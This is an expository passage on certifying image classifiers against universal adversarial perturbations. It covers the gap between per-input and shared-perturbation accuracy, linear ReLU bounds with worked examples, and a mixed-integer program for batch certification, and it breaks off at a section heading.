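# Certifying neural network robustness against universal adversarial perturbations

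## Universal perturbations and what a certificate against them states

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a single small change that an attacker can add to many different inputs to make a machine-learning classifier get many of them wrong. For an image classifier, it looks like a faint pattern of noise, the same on every picture. Certifying a classifier against UAPs means proving that no single change within a given size limit can cause more than a certain number of errors on a given set of inputs.

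A neural network classifier takes an input x, such as an image written as a list of pixel values, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. If the correct class is y, the margin against a rival class j is the score of y minus the score of j, and the network classifies x correctly when all its margins are positive. An attacker replaces x by x + δ, where the perturbation δ has one number for each pixel value. The radius ε is the largest amount by which δ may change any single pixel value, so ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. For pixel values between 0 and 1, *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) gives 10/255, about 0.04, as a popular choice of ε in attack research.

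### The discovery of universal perturbations

In early work on adversarial perturbations, the attacker solved a separate optimisation problem for each image to find a change that fooled the network. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single change can fool a network on most images. Their procedure runs through a set of images and builds up one perturbation. Whenever the current perturbation fails to alter the network's answer on an image, the procedure finds the smallest extra change that moves the perturbed image across the boundary into another class, adds it to the perturbation, and brings the total back within the permitted size. It stops once the perturbation fools the network on a target share of the set.

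"Universal adversarial perturbations" reports tests of perturbations computed from 10,000 ImageNet training images, with no pixel changed by more than 10 on a scale of roughly 0 to 255. The tests used 50,000 validation images that had played no part in the computation. CaffeNet changed its answer on 93.3% of these images, and the much deeper ResNet-152 on 84.0%. Even a perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 also fooled each of five other networks more than half the time.

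Universal perturbations appeal to attackers because the heavy computation happens only once, and the attacker then just adds the result to each input. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, regard them as a more realistic threat than input-specific perturbations because in many practical settings an attacker could not compute a new perturbation for each input in real time.

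### The quantity to certify

A fooling rate like 93.3% is the share of inputs on which the perturbation changes the network's prediction, regardless of the true label. Certificates usually count errors against the true label instead. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog and the perturbation changes the prediction to "cat", the image counts as fooled under the first convention but correct under the second. Some papers use both conventions. Xu and Singh call a perturbation adversarial for an input when the prediction differs from the true label, but define a UAP by changes from the network's original prediction. The two conventions agree on inputs that the network classifies correctly without the perturbation, but they can differ on other inputs, so subtracting a fooling rate from 100% does not necessarily give an accuracy.

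The definition that verifiers work with comes from Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*. (Their "universal perturbations" also include backdoor triggers, patterns that an attacker plants during training.) Take n inputs x₁, …, xₙ with true classes y₁, …, yₙ, and write mᵢⱼ(δ) for the margin of xᵢ + δ against the rival class j. The quantity is

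min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of (1/n) · (number of inputs i with mᵢⱼ(δ) > 0 for every j ≠ yᵢ).

The UAP accuracy of a network on n inputs is the share of them whose margins all stay positive when the same perturbation is added to every input, minimized over the permitted perturbations. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, call the task of bounding it on k given inputs the k-UAP problem. Since δ = 0 is a permitted perturbation, UAP accuracy cannot exceed the network's ordinary accuracy on the same inputs. Moving the minimum inside the count would let each input have its own worst perturbation, which is the ordinary per-input notion of robustness and a harsher test.

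Computing the minimum exactly is rarely feasible, so a verifier is used to prove a lower bound on it, the certified UAP accuracy. Zeng and colleagues call theirs the certified robust rate (CRR). If a verifier certifies 80% on 100 images at ε = 0.1, no single perturbation that changes each pixel by at most 0.1 can make the network misclassify more than 20 of those images.

The bound limits any single allowed perturbation to at most 20 errors on these 100 images. Different perturbations can cause errors on different images, so every image in the batch may be misclassified under some perturbation, and the bound does not identify 80 safe images. Extending the bound to unseen images takes a separate statistical argument. A perturbation that causes 20 errors also need not exist, since the certificate would be valid whether the true UAP accuracy were 80% or 95%.

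### A property of many runs

Most research on verifying neural networks concerns a single run of the network. For example, the local robustness claim "every image within ε of this one gets the label 7" is refuted by one image in that range that gets another label. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) contrast local robustness with relational specifications, which concern several runs together and which computer scientists class as hyperproperties. They count robustness to universal perturbations as a hyperproperty, although their paper is about a different one.

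Consider the claim that at least 80 of 100 images stay correctly classified under any shared perturbation. Refuting it requires a single δ that causes at least 21 errors; thirty errors from thirty different perturbations are not enough. A verifier must therefore account for the fact that all 100 runs receive the same δ, which a tool that examines each run separately ignores.

Testing the network with attacks cannot replace the proof. UAP accuracy is the minimum accuracy over all perturbations, so any δ that an attack finds gives only an upper bound on it. A failed attack does not rule out the infinitely many perturbations it did not try. An early experiment by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gives reason for caution about defences that look good against known attacks. They computed ten universal perturbations for the network VGG-F, trained it further on images carrying them, and then ran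 their procedure again on the retrained network. The new perturbation fooled it on 76.2% of the validation images, down from 93.7% for the original network but still too high to be safe.

The accuracy measured under attack is sometimes far higher than the accuracy a verifier can prove. For a normally trained ResNet-4B at ε = 16/255, Zeng and colleagues report that none of three attacks brought the average accuracy below 98.6%, while the certified rate was 0.33%. They list the dataset as CIFAR-10, but that is hard to reconcile with accuracies of 99% or with the much lower certified rates they give for CIFAR-10 elsewhere, so an easier dataset seems likelier. The true UAP accuracy presumably lies between the two figures, but we cannot tell from the experiment where. The attacks may have missed a much more damaging perturbation, or the proof technique may have given far too low a bound.

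### How a verifier bounds a ReLU network

A proof has to cover every permitted δ at once. The networks that these verifiers handle mostly use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each hidden unit computes z, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and outputs ReLU(z). *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) calls a ReLU active when z is positive and passes through unchanged, and inactive when z is negative and the output is 0. The rest of the computation is linear, so only the ReLUs make the proof difficult.

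The verifier begins by working out, for each unit, an interval from l to u that contains every value z can take as δ ranges over the permitted perturbations. If l ≥ 0, the unit is active throughout and ReLU(z) is just z. If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0. The uncertain units are those with l < 0 < u, where the graph of the ReLU has its kink inside the interval. For these the verifier gives up on the exact function and encloses it between two straight lines:

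- the upper line u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the graph;
- a lower line αz, with a slope α anywhere between 0 and 1.

Banerjee and Singh explain that any α in that range gives a line that stays below the ReLU. A verifier can therefore tune the slopes for the property it is checking, and the proof remains sound.

The next step is to push these lines through the network. A margin is a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs. In it the verifier replaces each uncertain ReLU by its lower line where the unit has a positive weight, and by its upper line where the weight is negative, so that the replacement can only decrease the total. This leaves a linear function of the outputs one layer further back. Repeating the step through all the layers gives a linear function of δ alone:

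aᵢⱼ · δ + bᵢⱼ ≤ mᵢⱼ(δ) for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

For input i, the margin of the correct class over rival class j is at least aᵢⱼ·δ + bᵢⱼ, a linear function of the perturbation δ. For a single input, the worst δ moves each coordinate by the full ε against the sign of its coefficient. This gives a minimum of bᵢⱼ − ε‖aᵢⱼ‖₁, where ‖aᵢⱼ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. If this minimum is positive for every rival class, no permitted perturbation can make the network misclassify that input.

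It helps to do one by hand. Let δ be a single number between −1 and 1, and let the only margin be

m(δ) = 0.6 − ReLU(δ) + ReLU(2δ − 1).

Its true minimum is 0.1, at δ = 0.5, so the input is safe. Now for the lines. The first ReLU receives values from −1 to 1 and has a minus sign in front, so the verifier uses its upper line, (δ + 1)/2. The second receives values from −3 to 1 and has a plus sign, so the verifier uses α(2δ − 1). The linear bound is

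0.6 − (δ + 1)/2 + α(2δ − 1).

With α = 0 the bound goes as low as −0.4, and with α = 1 as low as −2.4. The best slope is α = 1/4, where the terms in δ cancel and the bound is −0.15 everywhere. Tuning α removes much of the looseness, but the bound is still negative, so the verifier cannot certify an input that is in fact safe.

### Soundness, completeness and the cost of exact answers

A verifier is sound if it never certifies something false. The method of lines is sound because its replacements never overestimate the margin, so a positive bound is a proof. A verifier is complete if it also proves every true property, given enough time. The toy example shows that the method of lines is incomplete. When an incomplete verifier fails to prove a property, it may return a δ at which its bound is negative. Fukuda and colleagues call this a false alarm if the network behaves properly at that δ.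 In the example with α = 0, the bound is −0.4 at δ = 1, while the real margin is 0.6. Running the network at that δ reveals the false alarm but does not complete the proof.

One way to complete the proof is to split the problem by the sign of δ. When δ ≤ 0, the first ReLU in the example outputs 0, and choosing α = 0 for the second gives a bound of 0.6. When δ ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs δ, and the second receives inputs from −1 to 1. Choosing α = 1/2 for the second then gives a bound of 0.6 − δ + (δ − 0.5) = 0.1, which is the true minimum. Both bounds are positive, so a single split completes the proof.

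If a verifier splits on every uncertain ReLU, it no longer needs to approximate, so the method is complete. However, *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, 2024) points out that the number of cases grows exponentially, so practical tools split on a few ReLUs and keep linear approximations for the rest. With N ReLUs there can be 2^N cases. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested their own verifier had 300 ReLUs each, and 2^300 is about 10^90. Their algorithm succeeded because it could ignore most of the ReLUs during the search, but this is not guaranteed in general.

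Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Certifying against universal perturbations is hard even with one input. When n = 1, the share of correct inputs is either 0 or 1, so finding its minimum over δ means deciding whether that input is robust. Nine years later, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes the same choice for verifiers between approximate bounds and complete verification, which requires more computation.

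Exact verification becomes harder with more inputs. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be integers, can exactly encode a ReLU network's runs on k inputs. According to Banerjee and Singh, the number of integer variables grows in the worst case with the number of ReLUs times k, and the solving time grows exponentially with the number of integer variables. They consider solving such a program infeasible in practice even for small networks.

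Applying a complete single-run verifier to each input separately does not give a complete verifier for universal perturbations. It can establish that each of two images has a perturbation that makes the network misclassify it, but it cannot prove that no single perturbation works on both.

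## How sharing one perturbation changes the count

An attacker who can choose a different perturbation for each input can do at least as much damage as one who must use the same perturbation on all of them. Per-input certificates therefore also hold against UAPs, but they may be far too pessimistic.

### A mean of minima and a minimum of means

Let cᵢ(δ) be 1 if the network classifies xᵢ + δ correctly and 0 if it does not. With every δ limited to the radius ε, the two accuracies are:

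- per-input robust accuracy: (1/n) Σᵢ min_δ cᵢ(δ);
- UAP accuracy: min_δ (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ(δ).

Per-input robust accuracy is a mean of minima because each input gets its own worst δ before averaging, whereas UAP accuracy is a minimum of means because all n inputs share one δ.

Let δ* be a perturbation that attains the minimum in the UAP accuracy. For every input, min_δ cᵢ(δ) ≤ cᵢ(δ*), since δ* is one of the perturbations that the minimum ranges over. Averaging over the inputs gives

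(1/n) Σᵢ min_δ cᵢ(δ) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ(δ*) = min_δ (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ(δ).

Per-input robust accuracy never exceeds UAP accuracy. If a per-input verifier proves that 70 of 100 images are robust, no UAP can cause errors on more than 30 of the 100. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this already gives a certificate, but call it overly conservative because it ignores that all inputs share the same perturbation.

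Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, proved the same inequality for expected losses instead of counts. It holds because an attacker who can choose a perturbation for each input can choose the same one every time. They also describe intermediate cases in which the attacker chooses one perturbation per group of inputs. Merging two groups never helps the attacker, who could already have used the same perturbation on both.

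The same reasoning applies to certificates. Suppose a verifier can handle only 10 inputs at a time, so 100 inputs are split into ten batches. The average of the ten certified UAP accuracies is a valid lower bound for all 100 inputs together, although analyzing them jointly might prove a higher bound.

### An example with two inputs

Let the perturbation be a single number δ with |δ| ≤ 1, and take two inputs with one rival class each:

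- input A has the margin ReLU(δ + 0.5) − 0.3;
- input B has the margin 0.1 − δ.

The network misclassifies A when ReLU(δ + 0.5) ≤ 0.3, which means δ ≤ −0.2. It misclassifies B when δ ≥ 0.1.

| Perturbation | A | B | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ δ ≤ −0.2 | wrong | right | 1 of 2 |
| −0.2 < δ < 0.1 | right | right | 2 of 2 |
| 0.1 ≤ δ ≤ 1 | right | wrong | 1 of 2 |

An attacker can flip A with δ = −0.5 and B with δ = 0.5, so the per-input robust accuracy is 0 of 2. No δ flips both, so the UAP accuracy is 1 of 2. Even a complete per-input verifier can certify neither input, although no single perturbation causes two errors.

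The gap between the two accuracies depends on the radius. At ε = 0.15 an attacker can flip B but not A, so both accuracies are 1 of 2. The accuracies differ only at ε = 0.2, where A becomes vulnerable too.

More generally, each input has a failure region, the set of permitted perturbations that make the network misclassify it. Per-input robust accuracy is the share of inputs whose failure region is empty. UAP accuracy depends on how the regions overlap, because the worst δ is the one that lies in the most failure regions. If n inputs all have non-empty failure regions but no two of these overlap, the per-input robust accuracy is 0 and the UAP accuracy is (n − 1)/n. If all the regions share a point, both accuracies are 0.

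### Four accuracies in order

If a verifier uses the same linear bounds for both kinds of certificate, then

per-input certified accuracy ≤ certified UAP accuracy ≤ true UAP accuracy ≤ accuracy under the best attack found.

Here the certified UAP accuracy is the minimum, over all permitted δ, of the share of inputs whose linear bounds are all positive at δ. It is at least the per-input certified accuracy by the argument above, with "the network is correct at δ" replaced by "the linear bounds are positive at δ". It cannot exceed the true UAP accuracy because the linear bounds are sound. The last inequality holds because an attack tries only some of the permitted perturbations.

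If the two methods use different bounds, the per-input verifier can certify more inputs than the UAP verifier. In the earlier one-input example, even the best linear bound was negative, so the certified UAP accuracy from that bound is 0 of 1. A per-input verifier that splits the problem at δ = 0 certifies 1 of 1. Both numbers are valid lower bounds on the UAP accuracy, so a user can take the larger.

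A certificate can be low because some shared perturbation causes many errors, or only because the linear bounds are loose. For inputs A and B, the verifier replaces the ReLU in A's margin with a lower line α(δ + 0.5), and B's margin is already linear. With α = 1, the bound for A is δ + 0.2. At every δ, either δ + 0.2 or 0.1 − δ is positive, so the verifier certifies 1 of 2, which is the true value. With α = 0, the bound for A is −0.3 everywhere. Neither bound is positive at δ = 0.5, so the certificate drops to 0 of 2, even though the network still classifies A correctly there.

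*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) draws this distinction for per-input robustness, separating true robust accuracy from the share of inputs that an approximate verifier can certify. That share depends on how tight the approximation is. The paper calls it "empirical robust accuracy", which is confusing because other authors often use that phrase for accuracy under attack, an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

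Attacks help to tell the two causes apart. If the certified accuracy is 50% and an attack brings accuracy down to 52%, the weakness is real, and better bounds could raise the certified figure by at most two points. When the two numbers are far apart, as with the normally trained ResNet-4B that Zeng and colleagues tested, either cause could be responsible.

Accuracy under attack also depends heavily on the attack method. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) compares several methods for computing UAPs on the same six ImageNet networks. On average, SPGD fooled the networks on 37.2% of images and M-SGA on 65.0%.

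Most attacks maximise an average loss instead of the number of errors. Mummadi and colleagues point out that increasing the loss on different inputs requires changing the shared perturbation in different directions. The usual cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so an attack can reach a high average by making the network extremely confident in a few wrong answers while many other inputs are still classified correctly. Mummadi and colleagues therefore cap the loss on each input.

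Random trials cannot replace a good attack. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) considers an input near a flat decision boundary, the surface where two classes have equal scores. If a perturbation is drawn at random with Euclidean length up to r times the input's distance to the boundary, its chance of crossing in n dimensions is at most ½(1 − 1/r²)^(n/2). For r = 2 and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 colour image, this bound is less than 10⁻¹⁹².

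### Why failure regions overlap

The inequality between the two true accuracies does not give the size of the gap between them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, studied this question by analysing the shape of decision boundaries. They measured perturbations by Euclidean length and counted changed predictions, not errors. For simplicity, they assumed that every image lies at distance 1 from its nearest boundary, so a separate perturbation of length just over 1 is enough to change each prediction. Their two theorems bound the length that a shared perturbation needs.

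One theorem assumes that the boundary is flat near each image. It also assumes that the shortest paths from the images to their boundaries lie almost entirely in a common subspace of m dimensions, with m much smaller than the number of pixels. Under these assumptions, there is a vector v of length at most √(em)/(η(1 − ξ)) such that adding *or subtracting* v changes the prediction on all but a share η of the images. Here e ≈ 2.718, and ξ limits how far the shortest paths may stick out of the subspace.

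The choice of sign makes this weaker than a UAP. With a linear classifier and two balanced classes, a vector that pushes one class over the boundary pushes the other further from it, so no single vector can fool more than half of the inputs. The same limit applies to inputs A and B, because one fails for negative δ and the other for positive δ.

The flat model is also too crude for deep networks. The paper notes that the shortest paths typically span more dimensions than there are classes, which makes the bound too large to explain how easily UAPs fool these networks.

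The other theorem models the boundary near each image as a quadratic surface. It makes no assumption about the shortest paths. Instead, it requires a common m-dimensional subspace in which, for almost every image, the boundary bends round the image with a curvature of at least κ along most directions. A sideways step then crosses the boundary sooner than it would if the boundary were flat. Under these assumptions, a single vector of length at most

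κ^(−1/2) + κ^(−1) √(2 ln(2/η)/m)

changes the prediction on all but a share η + β of the images, where β is the share of directions in the subspace that may violate the curvature condition. This vector works with one sign for all of them, so it is a genuine UAP.

Both proofs switch the order of averaging over images and vectors. If a random vector from the subspace changes each image's prediction with probability at least p, then such vectors fool at least a share p of the images on average, so at least one vector must fool that share or more.

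The authors tested the idea on the small network LeNet, trained on CIFAR-10. They used only 100 training images to estimate the directions along which the boundary curves most on average. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions fooled nearly 85% of the validation images. Ordinary random noise must be five times as long to fool most images. Vectors built from the flat model did much worse. This is good evidence that shared curvature produced UAPs in the networks of that time. The theorems prove only that harmful perturbations exist, so they cannot certify that a network has none.

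A later theorem by Sutton and colleagues suggests that high dimension alone can make failure regions overlap. They assume a linear classifier and two classes spread over overlapping balls of radius 1, with no part of a ball much denser than the average. The probability that every perturbation pushing one input past the boundary by more than γ also flips a second random input of the same class is at least (1 − A(1 − γ²/4)^(n/2))², where n is the number of dimensions and A measures how unevenly the data are spread. For evenly spread data (A = 1) and γ = 0.1, this lower bound is about 96% with 3,072 dimensions and almost zero with 10.

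In this model, a perturbation that pushes inputs of one class toward misclassification still pushes inputs of the opposite class away from it. This conflict matters less when there are many classes. Mummadi and colleagues attacked an undefended network on 200 ImageNet classes and found that one UAP made it give nearly the same wrong answer for every image. If a perturbation makes a network assign every image to one class, only the images that belong to that class are still classified correctly. They make up half of a balanced two-class set, but one in 200 of a balanced 200-class set.

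### Measurements of the gap

Mummadi and colleagues defined the adversarial radius as the smallest ε at which separate perturbations for each input reach a chosen error rate, and the universal radius as the smallest ε at which a single perturbation applied to every input does. They could not compute either radius exactly, so they searched for the smallest successful attack of each kind, which gives an upper bound on the corresponding radius.

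They measured both radii only on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel. An attack succeeded if, on average, at least 95% of the pixels received the labels of a different scene that the attacker had chosen in advance. The table gives the upper bounds on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Standard adversarial training perturbs each training image separately, while shared adversarial training applies one perturbation to each small group of images.

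| Training | Per-image attack | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 11 | 62.5 |
| Shared adversarial | 5.9 | 111.7 |

The universal attack needed nearly 6 times the radius of the per-image attack on one network and 19 times on the other. Since both columns are upper bounds, a better universal attack might shrink these ratios. Making a network predict a whole target scene is also much harder than causing an error. Still, the paper gives a plausible reason for a real gap. A perturbation made for one image can erase that image's edges as well as add misleading patterns, whereas a universal perturbation can only add patterns, because it must work on images the attacker has not seen.

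*The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth, 2026) compares error rates directly by attacking a detector of AI-generated images. The attack could change values by at most 16/255, only within a strip covering 22% of the image height, and had to survive resizing and compression. The detector accepted 5.5% of the fakes as real with no attack, 34.5% when all the images shared one perturbation, and 78% when each image had its own.

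All the attacked images belonged to one class, so opposing classes cannot explain the difference. However, the 78% figure may be unreliable, because the same table lists 88.5% overall accuracy under the per-image attack. Accuracy could not be that high if the detector missed 78% of the fakes and fakes made up half of the test set.

The gap was much smaller for UNI2-h, a large model for analysing microscope images of tissue. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested it with a simple classifier on top. Its accuracy over nine tissue types was 97.37% without an attack. Perturbations computed separately for each image reduced accuracy to 0.00% on those images. One universal perturbation, limited to 20 on the 0 to 255 scale, reduced it to 12.27% on images that weren't used to compute the perturbation. Random noise of the same size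 had almost no effect.

If an attack leaves no image correctly classified, the per-input robust accuracy is exactly 0. The true UAP accuracy is at most the accuracy left by the universal attack. If both attacks had the same radius and images, the real gap between the two accuracies would therefore be at most 12.27 percentage points. This limit would hold even though the attacks optimized different objectives, because a better universal attack could only lower it.

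## Linear bounds in the perturbation and an integer program over the batch

To prove more than a per-input verifier can, a method must reason about a single δ shared by the whole batch. Zeng and colleagues present their method as the first to certify robustness against universal perturbations in this way. For each input, a bounding tool first computes linear functions of δ that lie below the network's margins. An integer program then finds the δ at which these functions certify the fewest inputs.

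### Linear bounds that share a variable

For the first stage, Zeng and colleagues use auto_LiRPA, an open-source library that bounds each ReLU between two lines and propagates these bounds through the network. They add a final layer that subtracts each other class's score from the correct class's score, so the library bounds the margins directly. Other tools that produce linear bounds would also work.

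Single-input verifiers usually compute the bound as a function of the perturbed image, ã·(x + δ) + b̃. Zeng and colleagues instead set the library to treat the image as a constant and δ as the only variable, which gives the form aᵢⱼ·δ + bᵢⱼ introduced earlier.

If the library bounds the ReLUs with the same lines in both forms, the two forms are the same function, with a = ã and b = ã·x + b̃. The second form is more convenient because the bounds for all the images depend on the same variable, δ. With n inputs and K classes, there are n(K − 1) bounds. For 100 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, this gives 900 linear functions with 784 coefficients each, one per pixel.

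The bounds are valid only at radii up to the ε for which the library computed them. Recomputing them at a smaller radius usually makes them tighter, because each ReLU then has a narrower interval of inputs.

A per-input verifier minimises each of the 900 functions separately by moving every pixel against the sign of its coefficient, which gives bᵢⱼ − ε‖aᵢⱼ‖₁. Two functions share a worst δ only if their coefficients don't have opposite signs at any pixel, which is unlikely with 784 pixels. The per-input verifier therefore adds up failures that may require different perturbations.

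Zeng and colleagues keep δ as a variable and solve one problem for the whole batch:

minimise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε the share of inputs i with aᵢⱼ·δ + bᵢⱼ > 0 for every j ≠ yᵢ.

The result is a valid certificate because the bounds never exceed the true margins.

Minimising this share is harder than minimising a linear function, because the share is constant over regions of δ and jumps where some bound changes sign. With two classes, each input has one bound, and the task is to find a δ that makes as many of the n bounds as possible zero or negative. Satisfying as many linear inequalities as possible is NP-hard in general. The second stage therefore needs integer variables even though it no longer involves the network.

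This formulation leaves out the clipping that attack software often applies to x + δ to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. If δ raises a pixel by 0.1, the pixel changes in an image where it was black but not in one where it was already white. The two images then receive different changes, so a certificate for a shared δ does not automatically cover them. A verifier could include the clipping in the network as ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1) for each pixel value v, though the extra ReLUs would make the bounds looser.

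### The program in Theorem 1

Theorem 1 of Zeng and colleagues turns the counting problem into a mixed-integer linear program. It has a binary variable qᵢ for each input, a binary variable sᵢⱼ for each input and rival class, and a large constant τ. The program is

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ qᵢ

subject to the following constraints, for every input i and all rival classes j and j′:

- −τ(1 − qᵢ) ≤ Σⱼ (aᵢⱼ·δ + bᵢⱼ)sᵢⱼ ≤ τqᵢ;
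- Σⱼ sᵢⱼ = 1;
- (aᵢⱼ·δ + bᵢⱼ)sᵢⱼ − τ(1 − sᵢⱼ) ≤ aᵢⱼ′·δ + bᵢⱼ′;
- qᵢ and every sᵢⱼ are 0 or 1, and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The variables sᵢⱼ select the hardest rival for input i, which is the class with the lowest bound at the current δ. Exactly one of them equals 1 for each input, and the third constraint ensures that no other rival has a lower bound. The hardest rival can change with δ. Suppose δ is a single number and an image of a 4 has the bound δ + 0.2 against class 9 and 0.3 − δ against class 1. At δ = 0, the hardest rival is class 9, with a bound of 0.2. At δ = 0.5, it is class 1, with a bound of −0.2.

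The sum in the first constraint equals the bound of the selected rival. If it is positive, the right-hand inequality forces qᵢ = 1, and the input counts as certified. If it is negative, the left-hand inequality forces qᵢ = 0. If it is zero, both values are allowed, and the solver sets qᵢ = 0 because it minimises the sum of the qᵢ. In the example, q is 1 at δ = 0 and 0 at δ = 0.5.

The constant τ switches constraints on and off. With qᵢ = 1, for instance, the first constraint keeps the selected bound between 0 and τ. The upper limit has no effect if τ is larger than any value the bound can take. Zeng and colleagues require τ to be at least Σⱼ |aᵢⱼ·δ + bᵢⱼ| for every input. Since this must hold at every permitted δ, a safe choice is the largest value of Σⱼ (|bᵢⱼ| + ε‖aᵢⱼ‖₁) over the inputs.

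If τ is too small, the constraints may rule out some permitted perturbations. If the worst δ is among them, the program would return a number that is too high, and the certificate would be false. An unnecessarily large τ does not change the optimum, but it makes the program harder to solve.

Zeng and colleagues prove the theorem by showing that neither problem has a lower minimum than the other. Given the δ that minimises the count of certified inputs, one can set each s to mark the hardest rival and each q to indicate whether that rival's bound is positive. These values satisfy all the constraints, so the program's optimum is no higher than the minimum count. Conversely, in any optimal solution of the program, the constraints force s to select the hardest rival and q to take the correct value. The optimum therefore equals the count of certified inputs at some permitted δ, so it is no lower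 than the minimum count. Since the integer program adds no error, any shortfall of the certificate below the true UAP accuracy comes from the linear bounds.

### A program without products

Strictly speaking, the constraints above are not linear, because they multiply δ by sᵢⱼ and both are variables. A standard trick removes the products. Write Lᵢⱼ for the bound aᵢⱼ·δ + bᵢⱼ, introduce a new variable wᵢⱼ to stand for the product Lᵢⱼsᵢⱼ, and add the constraints

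−τsᵢⱼ ≤ wᵢⱼ ≤ τsᵢⱼ and Lᵢⱼ − τ(1 − sᵢⱼ) ≤ wᵢⱼ ≤ Lᵢⱼ + τ(1 − sᵢⱼ).

If sᵢⱼ = 0, the first pair forces wᵢⱼ = 0. If sᵢⱼ = 1, the second pair forces wᵢⱼ = Lᵢⱼ. In both cases wᵢⱼ equals the product, and every constraint is linear.

There is also a simpler program with the same optimum. The solver wants qᵢ = 0 for as many inputs as possible, and any rival whose bound is at most zero allows this. It makes no difference whether that rival is the hardest one, so the third constraint is unnecessary. An input is lost if any one of its bounds is at most zero, and a single set of binary variables tᵢⱼ can express this:

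minimise n − Σᵢ Σⱼ tᵢⱼ

subject to

- aᵢⱼ·δ + bᵢⱼ ≤ Mᵢⱼ(1 − tᵢⱼ);
- Σⱼ tᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every input i;
- every tᵢⱼ is 0 or 1, and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Setting tᵢⱼ = 1 counts input i as uncertified because of rival j, and the first constraint allows this only where the bound is at most zero. The second constraint ensures that each input is counted at most once. Mᵢⱼ is the largest value the bound can reach, bᵢⱼ + ε‖aᵢⱼ‖₁, or 0 if that is negative, so the first constraint has no effect when tᵢⱼ = 0. The minimum is the number of inputs that stay certified under the worst shared δ.

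Banerjee and Singh also restate the method without products. They introduce a real variable for each bound and, for each input, a binary variable that indicates whether the smallest of that input's real variables is at least zero.

The simpler program is small enough to solve by hand for the earlier inputs A and B, whose margins are ReLU(δ + 0.5) − 0.3 and 0.1 − δ with |δ| ≤ 1. If the lower line for A's ReLU has slope 1, the bounds are δ + 0.2 and 0.1 − δ. Their largest values are 1.2 and 1.1, so the program is

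minimise 2 − t_A − t_B

subject to δ + 0.2 ≤ 1.2(1 − t_A), 0.1 − δ ≤ 1.1(1 − t_B) and −1 ≤ δ ≤ 1.

Setting t_A = 1 requires δ ≤ −0.2, and setting t_B = 1 requires δ ≥ 0.1. No δ satisfies both, so the minimum is 1 and the certificate is 1 of 2, which matches the true UAP accuracy.

### Counting the integer variables

The program in Theorem 1 has n variables q and n(K − 1) variables s, so nK binary variables. For 100 images and ten classes, that is 1,000, compared with 900 for the simpler program. Neither number depends on how many neurons the network has, because the bounding tool has already reduced the network to the coefficients a and b.

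An exact encoding needs binary variables for the ReLUs themselves. If a ReLU receives a value z between l and u, with l < 0 < u, a program can describe its output y exactly with one binary variable p and four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ up, y ≤ z − l(1 − p).

The constraints give y = z when p = 1 and y = 0 when p = 0. The same ReLU can be active for one image and inactive for another under the same δ, so each image needs its own copy of p. A network with 3,000 uncertain ReLUs would need 300,000 binary variables for 100 images.

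The first stage still takes longer for larger networks. According to Banerjee and Singh, the worst-case time to compute the linear bounds for one input grows with the square of the number of layers times the cube of the number of neurons. This is slow for a large network, but far better than exponential growth. Zeng and colleagues note that their method can never take less computation than the bounding tool it relies on, and they leave networks for ImageNet as an open problem.

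Banerjee and Singh ran the method on their own benchmarks and, like Zeng and colleagues, used the commercial solver Gurobi for the integer programs. The table gives average times for three small convolutional networks with about 80,000 parameters each. The second batch is always 2.5 times as large as the first.

| Network | Smaller batch | Larger batch |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training | 20 images: 2.66 s | 50 images: 31.76 s |
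| MNIST, adversarial training | 20 images: 0.93 s | 50 images: 5.13 s |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 10 images: 3.46 s | 25 images: 91.74 s |

Computing the linear bounds took at most 0.04 seconds in these tests, so the integer program accounts for nearly all the time. Solving it took about 12 times as long on the larger batch for the first network and 27 times as long for the third. Going from 25 images to several hundred could therefore be difficult for a network like the third, even though the number of binary variables grows only in proportion to batch size.

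For a larger MNIST network with 1.8 million parameters, the linear bounds, rather than the integer program, took most of the time. With 20 images, they took 1.85 seconds of the method's total 2.23. The integer program was apparently easier to solve than for the small network with standard training. However, the larger network had been trained for certification, and most of its images could be certified individually, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

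Banerjee and Singh attribute part of the slowness on large batches to unnecessary inputs in the program. If bᵢⱼ − ε‖aᵢⱼ‖₁ is positive for every rival, input i stays certified at every permitted δ, so a verifier can remove it from the program and add 1 to the result. They prove that this loses no precision. Zeng and colleagues' method keeps such inputs in the program.

### Stopping the solver early

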